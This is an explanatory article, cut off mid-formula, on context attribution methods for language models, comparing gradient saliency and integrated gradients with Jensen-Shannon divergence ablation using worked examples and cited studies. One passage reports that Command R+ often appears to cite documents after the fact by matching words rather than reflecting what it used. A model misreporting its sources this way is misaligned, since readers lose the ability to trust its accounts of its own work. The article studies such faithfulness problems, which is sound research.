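# Gradient saliency and Jensen-Shannon divergence for finding which context tokens drive a language model's output

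## The question of which context a model used

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a prompt shaped a language model's response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gave the problem that name. People now seldom send a model a question alone. Software adds documents, search results or earlier messages, and the answer may rest on any of them or on none. Knowing which ones the model used helps people check the answer and helps security teams find a document that an attacker has planted.

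Most methods give each piece of the supplied text an attribution score, a number representing its influence on the output. Gradient saliency scores a piece by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that piece. The Jensen-Shannon method deletes the piece and measures how much the model's predictions change.

### From text to a distribution over the next token

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its index in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model common in this literature, has about 152,000 entries. A lookup table turns each index into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a second step transforms each position on its own. After the last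 layer, a matrix converts the list of numbers at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains each component.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "two", "four" and "six", with logits of 5, 2 and 1. Their probabilities would be 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The output distribution is the set of probabilities for every possible next token. The software picks a token from it, appends that token to the text and runs the model again, so every token of a response has its own output distribution. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

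In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system looks for documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) used a typical setup that split Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens, retrieved 30 chunks for each question by keyword search, reranked them with a second model and kept the best five. The retrieved text is the context, the question is the query and the text that the model generates is the response. The model receives the context and query as one sequence of tokens, and the response includes no record of which of those tokens it depended on.

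### Two wings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Attributing Response to Context*. Their prompt contained a Wikipedia passage on mosquitoes, labelled "Context", and the question "How many wings does a mosquito have?", labelled "Query". The passage came from TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset. A small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, responded, "A mosquito has two wings."

One sentence of the passage lists the insect's parts, including "a pair of wings" and three pairs of legs, but does not contain the word "two". When Li and colleagues deleted the passage's sentences one at a time, deleting this one changed the model's predictions the most, and within the response the change was largest at the token "two".

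After "A mosquito has", the model computes an output distribution in which "two" ranks high. Saying that the sentence drove "two" means that this distribution would have been different if the sentence had been changed or removed. The claim therefore depends on which alternative is chosen for comparison. It also doesn't rule out other influences. The query mentions wings, the response has already named the mosquito, and the fact very probably appeared in the model's training data, in which case "two" might have ranked high without any passage.

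### Support and cause

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two tasks that had both been called "attribution". Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement. The paper lists several tests of support: whether the source contains the statement word for word, paraphrases it, or logically entails it. The mosquito sentence fails the word-for-word test for "two wings" but passes the other two, because "a pair" means two. None of these tests involves the model, so the same sentence would support the response even if a different model or a person had written it.

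Contributive attribution finds the sources that caused a model to generate a statement. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data, comparing the model with one trained without the document in question. The equivalent for prompts, which they suggested only in an appendix, compares the model's output with what it would have been without the source in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues based their version of context attribution on this second comparison.

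The text that causes an answer may not support it. Suppose the model had confused legs with wings and answered "six". Nothing in the passage supports that answer, so a corroborative method would return nothing, even though the list of body parts caused the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues emphasize such misreadings because a contributive method can point to the text that the model misread. A passage may also support an answer that the model would have given anyway. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to methods that match answers to documents by meaning in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, since a document can entail the answer without having influenced it.

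Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested how a model's prior knowledge affects attribution scores. They trained three open models further on a set of cybersecurity texts, so that they could tell which material the models had learned, and compared scores before and after. Scores fell for the three methods that use the probability of the response, and changed only slightly for the fourth, which uses the model's internal states. The researchers then mixed passages from the training texts with an equal number from texts the models had not trained on, and adapted each method to distinguish the two groups. The best result was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5.

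Trinh and colleagues count the falling scores as a failure because they think a passage that helps to answer the question should keep its score whether or not the model has already learned its content. That standard is disputable. If the model would say "two" just as confidently without the sentence, then a score near zero is the correct answer to the contributive question, and a reader who wants supporting evidence should ask the corroborative one. But the experiment does show that a low score is ambiguous, because a sentence can score low either when it is irrelevant or when it repeats what the model has learned.

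"Cause" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to a change in the response's wording or in its probability. Suppose that deleting the mosquito sentence lowers the probability of "two" from 0.95 to 0.70. The response would most likely still be "two wings", even though the deletion lowered its probability a fair amount. Worledge and colleagues define both kinds of cause for training data and recommend more work on the kind based on wording, because a change in probability need not change the meaning. Gradient saliency and the Jensen-Shannon method both work with probabilities or logits, so they can detect influence on a response whose wording would have stayed the same.

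### Faithful and plausible explanations

The same distinction applies to explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Highlighting "a pair of wings" is a highly plausible explanation of the output "two", but it is faithful only if those words influenced the prediction, which a reader cannot tell from the highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

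Showing that users do better with an explanation than without it doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights contain no information about what the model relied on.

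Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of attribution scores by checking whether the top-ranked sentence was the one the dataset marks as evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that agreement with human labels measures plausibility. Such agreement is some evidence of faithfulness only if the model used the sentence a person would have used, which is still in question.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether the citations a model writes for itself reflect the documents it used. They studied Command R+, a 2024 model trained to cite retrieved documents. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, typically two to four tokens long, appended each phrase to another document and ran the query again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited before. Wallat and colleagues infer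 that the model often generates an answer first and then finds a document with matching words. This inference is uncertain because the inserted phrase was part of the prompt on the second run and may have influenced the answer. They concede that their test assumes it did not. Still, a citation written by the model is weak evidence of what the model used.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find an input on which it goes wrong. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is on particular models and tasks. Six years later, there is still no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

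### A nudge and a removal

Contributive attribution requires comparing the model's output with what it would have produced from a different context. The methods in dispute make this comparison using two basic operations.

The first is a tiny nudge to an embedding. Choose an attribution target $f$, the quantity to explain, such as the logit of "two". Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the $i$-th context token. For a very small change $\delta$,

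$$f(e_i + \delta) \approx f(e_i) + \nabla_{e_i} f \cdot \delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} f$ gives, for each number in token $i$'s embedding, the rate at which the target $f$ changes as that number changes. Gradient saliency scores each token by the size of its gradient. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train models, computes the gradients for all tokens together, with a small multiple of the computation needed to run the model once. A nudged embedding generally matches no word in the vocabulary, so editing the text generally can't make the same change.

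Ablation, by contrast, is an edit. The experimenter removes a piece of the context, or blanks it out, and runs the model again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens; *DeltaTrace* (2026) overwrites them with the token that marks the end of a text. The response stays fixed, so that the second run yields new probabilities for the same words. Leave-one-out is the simplest systematic version: it ablates one piece at a time and keeps all the rest. With context $C$, query $Q$ and response $R$, a common leave-one-out score for piece $c_i$ is

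$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus c_i, Q),$$

the amount of log-probability that the response loses when $c_i$ goes. As Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, point out, computing this directly for $n$ pieces takes $n$ runs of the model, which becomes prohibitive when the pieces are single tokens in a long prompt.

The two operations can give very different results. Suppose a variable $s$ controls how strongly the mosquito sentence is present, from absent ($s=0$) to fully present ($s=1$), and the probability of "two" is $1/(1+e^{-(10s-3)})$. At $s=1$ the probability is 0.999 and the curve is almost flat. Extending its slope back to $s=0$ predicts a drop of about 0.009, but removing the sentence actually lowers the probability by about 0.95, to 0.047. This function is invented, but the problem also arises in practice. *DeltaTrace*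 starts from the observation that derivatives at the original input generally cannot reconstruct the change that masking causes, and Liaw and colleagues warn that linear approximations can underestimate the effect of deletion.

Removing tokens is an imperfect check on gradient scores. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, recommends ablation as the ground truth for checking other scores, but cautions that deleting tokens creates unnatural inputs, on which a model may behave in ways it normally would not.

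### Measuring how far a distribution moves

The leave-one-out score above looks only at the tokens that the model actually generated. Ablation changes the whole output distribution, though, and a measure of the whole change has to compare two distributions. The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let $P$ be the output distribution with the full context and $Q$ the distribution after ablation. Then

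$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log_2 \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and the result is in bits. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "two" and "four", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when the mosquito sentence is present and 0.5 each when it is absent. The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is 0.53 bits. Swapping the distributions gives 0.74 bits, so the result depends on their order. KL divergence also has no upper limit. If ablation cut the probability of "two" to one in a million, the divergence would rise from 0.53 to about 17 bits, and a single token could dominate the total for a long response. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average.

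Researchers take four positions on how to determine which context a model used. Some use gradients to measure how sensitive the output is to each token. Li and colleagues measure how much the output distribution shifts when text is removed. Others combine the two approaches. Qi and colleagues, for example, use KL divergence to find the response tokens that depend on the context, then use gradients to trace those tokens back to particular words in it. Sceptics distrust all such scores because a score can look reasonable, and even agree with other scores, without reflecting what the model used.

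## Gradient saliency: influence as sensitivity to small changes

Gradient saliency scores every token in the prompt with one forward pass and one backward pass. Leave-one-out needs 5,001 forward passes to do the same for a 5,000-token prompt.

Gradient saliency also avoids the unnatural inputs that ablation can create, because it takes the gradient at the original prompt. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raise the same concern about altered images in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The gradient also depends only on the function that the network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input have the same gradients, even if they are built differently. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and show that some rival methods lack it.

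Among all tiny nudges of the same length $\varepsilon$, the one along the gradient changes the attribution target $f$ the most, by about $\varepsilon \lVert \nabla f \rVert$. The score, which is the length of the gradient, is therefore the most that a tiny nudge can change $f$, per unit of nudge. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) proves this for language models and uses it to define a token's influence.

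### From pixels to words

The idea came from image classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in magnitude. They called the resulting picture a saliency map.

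They then used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. With five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their network had learned only from image labels, not object locations, so the gradients contained real but rough information about location.

Jiwei Li and colleagues (2015) extended the method to text in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. A word can't change by a small amount, so they took derivatives with respect to its embedding. They trained three recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. In "I hate the movie", the word "hate" had high saliency in all three.

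Saliency was misleading for a longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the simplest network, only the second clause had high saliency. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative, and it confidently labelled the second clause positive when given that clause alone. The first clause must therefore have determined the classification, despite its low saliency. Jiwei Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation where a network is highly nonlinear.

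They also took derivatives of word predictions in a network that reads a sentence and then reproduces it. When the network was about to generate "hate", saliency was high around "hate" in the input. Gradient saliency for language models works the same way, one generated token at a time.

### Computing a score

The first step is to choose the attribution target $f$, which must be a single number. For the earlier mosquito prompt, with "A mosquito has" as the response so far, $f$ can be the logit of "two".

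Next, a forward pass runs the model and stores the intermediate results. The backward pass then starts at $f$ and works towards the input. At each layer, it uses the chain rule to multiply the derivative of $f$ with respect to the layer's outputs by the layer's own derivative, which gives the derivative of $f$ with respect to the layer's inputs. Through attention, one position can affect many later ones, so the backward pass adds up the contributions from all of them. When it reaches the input embeddings, every token has a gradient vector $g_i = \nabla_{e_i} f$ with as many components as its embedding.

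One backward pass covers all the input tokens because there is only one output number to differentiate. A second target, such as the logit of "wings" one step later, needs another pass.

The last step reduces each vector to one number. Gradient saliency usually takes the Euclidean norm,

$$s_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_d g_{i,d}^2},$$

where $d$ runs over the components. Suppose a token's gradient is $(0.3, -0.4)$. Its norm is 0.5, the sum of its absolute values is 0.7 and its mean is $-0.05$.

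The choice among these matters. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) trained text classifiers on data containing planted shortcuts, tokens that gave away the correct label, and checked whether each method ranked those tokens at the top. With a single-token shortcut in short film reviews, the norm had a precision of 0.95 and the mean only 0.28. The mean did badly because positive and negative components cancel. But the norm is not always better. With the same kind of shortcut in a dataset of toxic comments, its precision was 0.37 and the mean's was 0.59.

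### Signs and the size of the input

Because a norm is never negative, a token that pushes the model towards "two" can have the same score as one that pushes it towards "six". In the mosquito passage, the phrase about a pair of wings and the phrase about three pairs of legs could both rank high, even though they push the model towards different answers.

The sign of a gradient component is rarely informative, because a single component of an embedding rarely has a clear meaning. Images have a similar problem. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it easier to recognise, while brightening a dark ball on a white background makes it harder. The gradients for the two balls differ in sign, although both balls matter to the classifier.

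Input times gradient yields a usable sign by multiplying the gradient by the embedding, component by component, and adding up the products:

$$a_i = e_i \cdot g_i = \textstyle\sum_d e_{i,d}\, g_{i,d}.$$

The formula follows from the approximation for a small nudge. If the nudge is $\delta = -e_i$, which sets the embedding to zero, the approximation predicts that $f$ will fall by $e_i \cdot g_i$. This prediction is exact in a linear model. For the gradient $(0.3, -0.4)$ and an embedding of $(-1, 2)$, the score is $-0.3 - 0.8 = -1.1$, which means the token counts against the target.

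Of course, wiping out the whole embedding is not a small nudge, so in other models the prediction can be far off.

Multiplying also mixes the size of the input into the score. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a black ball. If black is stored as 0, the ball gets a score of zero whatever its gradient. Token embeddings are almost never zero, but their lengths vary, so when two tokens have equally large gradients, the one with the longer embedding tends to score higher. In the shortcut tests by Bastings and colleagues, input times gradient had a precision of 1.00 with single-token shortcuts in all three datasets. With another type of shortcut in longer film reviews, its precision fell to 0.35, below the norm's 0.50.

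### Averaging over noise

Saliency maps of photographs tend to be speckled, with high scores at seemingly random pixels. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this was because the derivatives fluctuate with tiny changes to the image. They added noise too faint for a person to see to one image, then tracked the derivatives at a single pixel along the straight line between the two versions. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives changed sharply.

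Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_{e_i} f(e + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $e$ stands for all the embeddings together and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and the maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies. At that setting the method costs 50 backward passes instead of one.

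Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare with, so they judged the results by eye on a sample of 200 images. They admit that the speckles could faithfully show a network that relies on scattered pixels. In that case, smoothing would make the map less faithful, even though it looks more plausible. They also trace the jumpiness partly to the sharp corners of the activation functions in image networks. Most current language models use smooth activation functions, so this explanation may not apply to them.

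### Saturation and integrated gradients

A more serious problem, already visible in the invented curve for the mosquito sentence, is that a gradient can be close to zero at an input that matters a lot. Let the target be

$$z = 3\tanh(x_1) + 0.5\,x_2,$$

with $x_1 = 2.5$ and $x_2 = 1$. The function $\tanh$ rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1. At 2.5 it has almost levelled off, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is only about 0.08, while the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 0.5. Saliency ranks $x_2$ first by a factor of six. But setting $x_1$ to zero lowers $z$ by 2.96, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 0.5. The ranking is wrong, by about the same factor. This is saturation: the input has already had its effect, and a little more or less of it makes no difference.

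Input times gradient doesn't solve the problem, because multiplying 0.08 by 2.5 gives 0.20, which is still less than 0.5. SmoothGrad hardly helps either, because the noisy copies of the input stay on the flat part of the curve.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The user picks a baseline $e'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and the method collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input. The score of component $d$ of token $i$ is

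$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,d} = (e_{i,d} - e'_{i,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{i,d}}\, d\alpha,$$

and the token's score is the sum over its components. In the example, with a baseline of zero, the line passes through the steep part of $\tanh$, and the scores are 2.96 and 0.5.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.08 | 0.50 |
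| Input times gradient | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.25$ | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.96 | 0.50 |
| Actual drop when the input is set to zero | 2.96 | 0.50 |

The two scores add up to 3.46, which is exactly the difference between $z$ at the input and $z$ at the baseline. The scores always add up to this difference. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all components, of the derivative times $(e_{i,d} - e'_{i,d})$, and integrating that rate gives the total change in $f$. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

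Completeness is also a practical check, because software approximates the integral by summing gradients at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. In the example, the score of $x_1$ should be 2.96, but it comes out at 2.23 with five steps and 2.89 with 50. Comparing the sum of all the scores with 3.46 reveals the shortfall at five steps.

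This example is favorable to integrated gradients because the two inputs don't interact, so each score has to equal the effect of removing that input. Tokens in a language model do interact, and completeness guarantees only the sum of the scores, not that each token's score equals its leave-one-out effect.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If it were $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, the scores would be 0.07 and 0.5, and $x_2$ would rank first again. Those scores are correct too, but they measure the change from a different starting point, and moving $x_1$ from 2 to 2.5 makes little difference. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. They concede that this baseline is not a valid input, since no text has such embeddings, and the points along the line match no text either.

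They also offer a mathematical argument for the method. If swapping two input features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, it seems fair to give them equal scores. Among methods that add up gradients along a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients, which uses the straight path, always does this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods whose scores add up to a total, lists several such uniqueness results. It cautions that each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still rests on assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues also note that averaging over several paths yields other methods that meet the same conditions.

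### Logit, probability or log-probability

All these methods need an attribution target, and the scores can change with it. For a target token $t$, the gradients of the log-probability and the probability are

$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_u p_u \nabla z_u, \qquad \nabla p_t = p_t\, \nabla \log p_t,$$

where $z_u$ is the logit of token $u$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The gradient of the logit is $\nabla z_t$ alone, without the sum. It therefore ignores what happens to the competing tokens.

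In the three-word vocabulary from earlier, "two", "four" and "six" have logits of 5, 2 and 1. Suppose that strengthening a context token raises the logit of "two" by 0.1 and the logit of "four" by 0.5. With the logit as the target, the token supports "two". But the probability of "two" falls from 0.936 to 0.917, because the logit of "four" rises more.

In a separate experiment, Simonyan and colleagues generated an image to represent each class by adjusting pixels to maximise the class's logit. They preferred the logit because maximising the probability could succeed by making the other classes less likely, and it produced less clear images. Someone who wants to know what a classifier has learned about geese may want to leave the other classes out. But competition between tokens matters for context attribution, since the model's response depends on which token comes out ahead, and adding the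 same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Probabilities have a drawback of their own. When only two tokens, $t$ and $s$, have any real chance, the formulas reduce to

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1 - p_t)\,\nabla(z_t - z_s), \qquad \nabla \log p_t = (1 - p_t)\,\nabla(z_t - z_s).$$

The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ is 0.25 at $p_t = 0.5$ but about 0.01 at $p_t = 0.99$, so the gradients are about 25 times smaller for the same sensitivity in the logits. This is saturation again, this time in the softmax. The log-probability also saturates when the model is nearly certain of $t$, where its factor is also 0.01, but not when $t$ is unlikely. At $p_t = 0.01$ its factor is 0.99, while the probability's is again about 0.01. The log-odds, $\log (p_t/p_s) = z_t - z_s$, have no such factor.

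For a single response token, the factor is the same for every context token, so it can't change a ranking by saliency or by input times gradient. It matters when someone adds up scores over a whole response, because response tokens with probability near 1 contribute almost nothing. It also matters for integrated gradients, since the factor changes along the path.

Using log-probability as the target lets gradient scores be compared directly with ablation scores. The usual leave-one-out score is a difference in log-probability, so the gradient method estimates the same quantity that ablation measures.

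Inseq, an open-source attribution toolkit, lets the user choose the target. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus et al., 2024) lists more than ten built-in target functions, including probability, entropy and the difference between two candidate words. A saliency map is therefore hard to interpret unless its target is stated. In an example from *Jacobian Scopes*, the small model LLaMA-3.2 1B completes a description of a person's politics. The influential token was "Columbia" when the target was the logit of "liberal", and the pair "the South" when the target was the logit of "conservative".

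### What the scores assume

Reading a gradient as influence requires two assumptions. One is local linearity, meaning that the slope at the actual input is a guide to the effect of larger changes. This fails in the $\tanh$ example and seems to fail for the sentence about the interesting plot. Zhang, Wang and colleagues add in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* that errors in the linear approximation may build up over the many layers of a transformer. Integrated gradients rely less on local linearity but require choosing a baseline.

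The other is that sensitivity to embeddings that belong to no token is informative about real tokens. Suppose embeddings had two components and the vocabulary had three tokens, at $(1, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. If the gradient at the first token is $(0, 10)$, the token's saliency is 10, which may be the highest in the prompt. But the direction from the first token to either of the others is perpendicular to the gradient, so by the same linear approximation, replacing it with either one doesn't change the target.

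Real vocabularies are less extreme, but 152,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions still leave most directions empty. It is plausible that the network is most sensitive in directions that distinguish real tokens, since it learned its weights from them, but we can't tell from the gradient norm alone whether this is true.

### Choosing tokens for steering

*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies and compares several of these methods for steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it more truthful. It uses gradient scores to choose which tokens to build the vector from.

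They used 50 examples, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response. The attribution target was the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. They computed integrated gradients in five steps and summed each token's components into one signed score. Then they replaced the three tokens with the highest positive scores with a neutral baseline, did the same separately for the three most negative, and recorded how the model's internal state changed each time. They used the main direction of these changes across the 50 examples as the steering vector.

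Nguyen and colleagues also tested the scores by ablation on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Removing the tokens with strongly negative scores made the models favour the preferred response much more, and removing those with strongly positive scores had the opposite effect. The sign of a score therefore matched the direction of the token's influence, at least for tokens with strongly positive or negative scores.

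In the comparison, only the method of choosing tokens varied. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy (%) on TruthfulQA, on Toxigen, which tests for toxic content, and on FaithEval, which tests whether a model sticks to the context it receives.

| Choice of tokens | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 |
| Random | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
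| Plain gradient | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.4 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 59.8 |

Integrated gradients did best on average, even with only five steps. Steering with random tokens produced more than a quarter of the improvement over the unsteered model, so attribution accounts for only part of it. On FaithEval, the task closest to context attribution, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored nearly the same.

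The plain gradient may have been at a disadvantage, because the procedure needs signed scores and a norm can't supply them. If Nguyen and colleagues summed the plain gradient's components, as they did for integrated gradients, the result was a constant multiple of the mean, the reduction that did so badly on short film reviews in the shortcut tests. The comparison is also indirect, since it measures how well the steered model performs, not whether the scores reflect what the model used.

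The choice of target mattered less. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the difference between the two responses with the log-probability of one response at a time, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 47.4% to 45.3% for Llama and from 59.9% to 57.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### HIGH or LOW

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, used gradients on a task with a one-word response. They gave four open-weight models short descriptions of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was HIGH or LOW. Some prompts added a sentence on how costly a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

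The two-way choice made the log-odds a natural target. A model can write "HIGH", "High" or "high", so the researchers first added up the probabilities of all such variants:

$$S = \log \frac{\sum_{v \in \mathrm{HIGH}} p(v)}{\sum_{v \in \mathrm{LOW}} p(v)}.$$

The two groups together always had at least 98% of the probability, so the target left out very little. The attribution method was input times gradient, with the model's internal activations in place of the embeddings. The score for each token position and layer was the activation multiplied elementwise by the gradient of $S$, then summed. A positive score means a push towards HIGH.

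They published maps for one high-risk patient, a 50-year-old woman with a plasma glucose reading of 148, at three layers of Llama-3.1-70B. At the first layer, high scores were scattered over words such as "diabetes", "pregnancies" and "glucose" and the number "148". Different tokens stood out at a middle layer, and almost none did at the last layer. When they told the model in the prompt that both kinds of error were equally bad, several tokens, including "148" and "diabetes", switched from pushing the output towards HIGH to pushing it towards LOW.

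The switch fits the models' behaviour across the whole set of patients, where the same sentence moved all four towards LOW, the 70B model most. But this is one patient, and Liu, Ding and colleagues call the comparison illustrative rather than a statistical test. We also can't conclude that the model treats a high glucose reading as a sign of low risk, because the score is a local estimate for the activation at that position, where attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens.

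The map at the last layer is empty because, after that layer, the model computes its prediction from the final position alone. Every earlier position therefore has a gradient of exactly zero, no matter how much the model relied on the patient's details in earlier layers.

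## Jensen-Shannon divergence: influence as the change when text is removed

Deleting a piece of the context and running the model again avoids the problem of near-zero gradients. Li and colleagues measure the resulting change with Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which has a maximum of 1 bit. On the invented curve for the mosquito sentence, JSD is 0.86 bits if "two" has only one alternative, even though the slope there is almost zero.

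### Measuring from the midpoint

Jianhua Lin introduced JSD in *Divergence Measures Based on the Shannon Entropy* (1991). With $P$ and $Q$ again standing for the output distributions before and after a deletion, the midpoint $M$ gives each token the average of its two probabilities, $M(v) = \tfrac12\big(P(v) + Q(v)\big)$. JSD is the average KL divergence of $P$ and $Q$ from this midpoint:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

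Take a vocabulary of three tokens, and suppose that a deletion makes "four" more likely than "two".

| Token | $P$ | $Q$ | $M$ | Contribution to JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.113 |
| four | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.198 |
| six | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.006 |

The KL divergence from the midpoint is 0.362 bits for $P$ and 0.272 bits for $Q$, so the JSD, which is their average, is 0.317 bits. Compared directly, the KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is 1.20 bits, and that of $Q$ from $P$ is 1.78 bits.

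JSD is symmetric because swapping $P$ and $Q$ does not change the midpoint $M$. It is also finite. Since $M(v)$ is at least half of $P(v)$, the ratio $P(v)/M(v)$ is at most 2 and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1. The same holds for $Q$, so each KL divergence is at most 1 bit, and so is their average. JSD reaches 1 bit only when no token has a positive probability in both distributions.

JSD can be explained with a guessing game. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin, draws a token from $P$ if it lands heads and from $Q$ if it lands tails, and shows you the token. JSD is the average amount of information that the token gives you about the coin toss, so it can be at most one bit. In the example, heads is 3 times as likely as tails if you see "two", and tails is 12 times as likely as heads if you see "four". "Four" therefore contributes more to the total, although the probability of "two" changed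 more.

JSD is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because the JSD between two distributions can be larger than the sum of their JSDs to a third. The JSD between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is 1 bit, but each is only 0.31 bits from $(0.5, 0.5)$, for a total of 0.62. Endres and Schindelin (2003) proved in *A new metric for probability distributions* that the square root of JSD is a distance. In this example, the square roots of the two smaller values add up to 1.12, which is more than the direct value of 1.

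For attribution, the square root of the divergence matters mainly because it is easy to use by mistake. The *jensenshannon* function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root, not the divergence. This can't change the ranking of sentences for a single response token, but it can when scores are summed over several tokens. Suppose that deleting sentence A produces a divergence of 0.36 bits at one token, and deleting sentence B produces 0.04 bits at each of four tokens. A ranks higher by the sum of divergences (0.36 to 0.16), but B ranks higher by the sum of square roots (0.8 to 0.6).

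### Deleting one sentence at a time

Li and colleagues presented ARC-JSD at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The method is a form of leave-one-out that uses JSD to measure change.

The model first generates a response from the full context and the query. The method then splits the context into sentences, deletes the first one, and runs the model again on the shortened prompt. In this second run, the old response is kept fixed, which is called teacher forcing, and the model computes its next-token distribution at each position. This keeps the two runs aligned, so the fourth distribution in each run follows "A mosquito has". The method computes the JSD between the two distributions at every position and adds up the results. It then restores the first sentence, deletes the second, and repeats the process for each remaining sentence.

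Write $P_j$ for the distribution from which the model picks the $j$-th response token given the full context, and $Q_j^{(i)}$ for the same distribution without sentence $c_i$. The score of the sentence is

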